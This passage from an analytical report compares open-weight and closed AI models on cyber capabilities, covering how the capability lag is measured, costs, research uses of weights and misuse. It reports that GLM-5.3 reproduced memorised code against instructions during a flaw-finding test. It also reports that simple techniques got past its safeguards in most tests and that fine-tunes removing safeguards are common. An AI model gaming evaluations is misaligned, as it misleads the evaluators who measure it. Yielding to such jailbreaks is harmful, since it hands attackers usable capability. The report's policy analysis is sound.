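Familiar test material can also inflate a score without deliberate training for the test. The security company Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws planted in open-source code. According to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), memorised code contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. The model repeatedly reproduced memorised code even when Irregular prohibited it. Closed models also use memorised code, so memorisation shortens the measured lag only if it helps open-weight models more.

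Unequal elicitation can bias the measured lag in either direction. CAISI used a special prompt from Z.ai for GLM-5.2's mathematics tests, and scores were 5–10% lower without it, so an evaluator who didn't know about the prompt would have found a longer lag. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it did not tune its setup to them. A poor hosting service can also lower an open-weight model's scores, so CAISI ran the downloaded weights itself and checked that it could reproduce the developer's result on one benchmark.

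Runs with the same token budget can also differ widely in price. AISI estimated that a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. For the price of one Opus run, a user could make about 71 attempts with V4 Pro. The extra attempts would shorten the lag if V4 Pro sometimes succeeded, but would help little if it always got stuck at the same step.

Whether the lag is measured to a model's announcement or to the release of its weights matters less. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks after announcing the model, so using the later date adds two weeks to its lag.

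The evaluators also have their own interests. DeepSeek and Z.ai want their models to look competitive, and Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3. When NIST, which houses CAISI, announced an evaluation of DeepSeek in 2025, it quoted the US commerce secretary saying "American AI dominates". But CAISI chose its benchmarks in advance and published its method, which makes its results more credible than that announcement alone would suggest.

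### Why a lag is not the effect of access

The access contrast keeps the model fixed, while a lag compares two different models. GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6, for example, differ in training data, design and developer. If Anthropic published the weights of its best model, the lag would fall to zero without that model becoming more capable, but anyone with the hardware could then retrain it and run it unobserved.

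Moonshot released Kimi K3 as a hosted model on July 16, 2026, and scheduled the weights for July 27. A trial that gave one group the hosted model and another group the weights would measure an effect of access, but a comparison of Kimi K3 with GPT-5.5 would not.

CAISI switched off the closed models' external filters when measuring their capabilities, but left their trained refusals in place. Its estimate of the lag therefore describes what the models can do, and the public may get less from the closed ones. AISI also treats the lag as a gap in capability, and uses it to estimate how long defenders have to prepare before today's closed capabilities may become available without the same safeguards.

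For a malicious user, a weaker model that complies may be more useful than a stronger one that refuses. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of Anthropic's simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion, but CAISI found something similar for the previous model, GLM-5.2, which refused most openly malicious cyber requests but none of ten exploit-building tasks. Someone without approved access to a closed model could therefore get more usable capability from an open one, even though open models trail by several months.

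### What researchers use the weights for

The clearest evidence of legitimate use comes from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It analysed more than 250 publications that used open models in ways that required access to the weights, and more than 130 that used closed models. It grouped the researchers' uses of the models into eight categories.

- Five uses are possible only with the weights. They include training a model further to expand its general knowledge, compressing it, combining it with other models, and measuring how it runs on particular hardware.
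- Two uses, fine-tuning a model for a task and examining its internal workings, mostly need the weights. Some closed services allow them, but usually with little control.
- Prompting does not need the weights.

Researchers with closed models did almost nothing except prompt them. This shows that access to the weights lets researchers study different questions, a benefit that comparing benchmark scores would miss. For example, a closed model may score higher on every test and still be useless for studying how compression affects a model.

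CSET selected the first group of papers because their research required the model weights, so the review cannot show what share of all open-model use requires them. The review also covers only published research. Nearly 90% of the papers using open models had an author at an academic institution, and about 50% had one at a company. Criminals and companies that adapt a model for internal use have much less reason to publish.

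Defenders also use open-weight models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can help stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, calls this overstated, because a ransomware group can change its methods in a week and a hospital cannot. The incident shows that an open model was useful to a defender with strong technical staff, but not how many hospitals could use one the same way.

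### Modified models and reports of misuse

Casper and colleagues write that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards, and that researchers have also found versions tuned for malicious tasks. Modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, which is the strongest evidence in their review that people misuse open weights.

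The count of text models is harder to interpret. It shows that people commonly remove refusals and share the resulting models, but it doesn't measure how many people use them. Some of the thousands may be near-copies that nobody runs, and a single popular one could have a very large audience. People also have legitimate reasons to want a model that refuses less, such as security testing.

Misuse reports cannot be used to determine which type of access leads to more harm, because a provider can investigate and report misuse of its hosted model, but nobody can monitor downloaded copies in the same way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people misuse hosted models 1,000 times and downloaded models 3,000 times. If providers detect 30% of the hosted misuse and investigators detect 1% of the downloaded misuse, there will be 300 reports about hosted models and 30 about downloaded ones, even though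 misuse of downloaded models was three times as common.

Investigators can find some misuse from the outside, by examining harmful images, malicious software or models offered for download, so a lack of reports doesn't necessarily mean that a great deal of misuse is hidden. Better estimates would need a method that detects misuse equally well for every kind of model, such as examining a random sample of cyberattacks for signs of AI use. Even then, investigators might struggle to identify which model was used.

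### What the largest models cost to run and tune

A downloaded model costs nothing to copy, but the largest ones need a lot of hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Kimi K3’s Cyber Capabilities Are Real* (Park, 2026). GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller model whose weights Z.ai also published, has 320 billion, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Few costs have been published for tuning models of this size, so the following figures are calculated from assumptions of one byte per parameter to run the model, 16 bytes per parameter to train every weight with a standard method, 141 gigabytes of memory per H200 processor, and rent of $4 per processor-hour, which Maiwald and colleagues assumed for the older H100.

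| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Memory to hold the weights | 2.8 terabytes | 320 gigabytes |
| H200s needed to run it | 20 | 3 |
| Rent while running | $80 an hour | $12 an hour |
| Memory to train every weight | 44.8 terabytes | 5.1 terabytes |
| H200s needed to train it | 318 | 37 |
| Rent while training | About $1,270 an hour | About $150 an hour |

These are minimums, because a model also needs memory for the text it is processing. Stronger compression would reduce the hardware needed to run the model but lower its quality somewhat. Training a small adapter instead of every weight would bring the cost of tuning the model much closer to the cost of running it. Wages for people who can do the work and good training data would add to these costs.

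Running Kimi K3 continuously for a month would cost about $58,000 at these prices. The same money would pay for nearly 1,300 of AISI's long GLM-5.2 runs at Z.ai's advertised prices. Most users will therefore find it cheaper to pay a company that hosts an open-weight model than to run a very large one themselves. That company can log their requests and close their accounts, much as the provider of a closed model can. Using the largest models with complete privacy is expensive, but an attacker who needs one for only a few hours can rent the processors for just that long.

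A single harmful project may cost little. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working exploits before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 per release across six releases. Kumari reports that in Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 Flash produced a Chrome exploit from known flaws for $20.40 in API charges and 20 minutes of human attention. Researchers ran both tests, though, and a novice might not have known what to ask for or how to recognise a working result.

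The most capable model a novice can practically download may be a small one. Epoch reported in August 2025 that models able to run on a consumer graphics processor matched frontier performance within a year. A novice who wants a more capable model can use a hosted version of a larger one without owning the hardware to run it.

Some organisations run a model themselves because they can't send their source code or vulnerability reports to an outside provider, and others because they want a model that no provider can change or retire. They also take over the provider's duties. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* lists access controls, logging, monitoring and testing among the tasks for an organisation running GLM-5.2. A large company or a well-funded criminal group can spread the costs of hardware and staff over many projects, so both are better placed than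 a novice to benefit from retraining a very large model.
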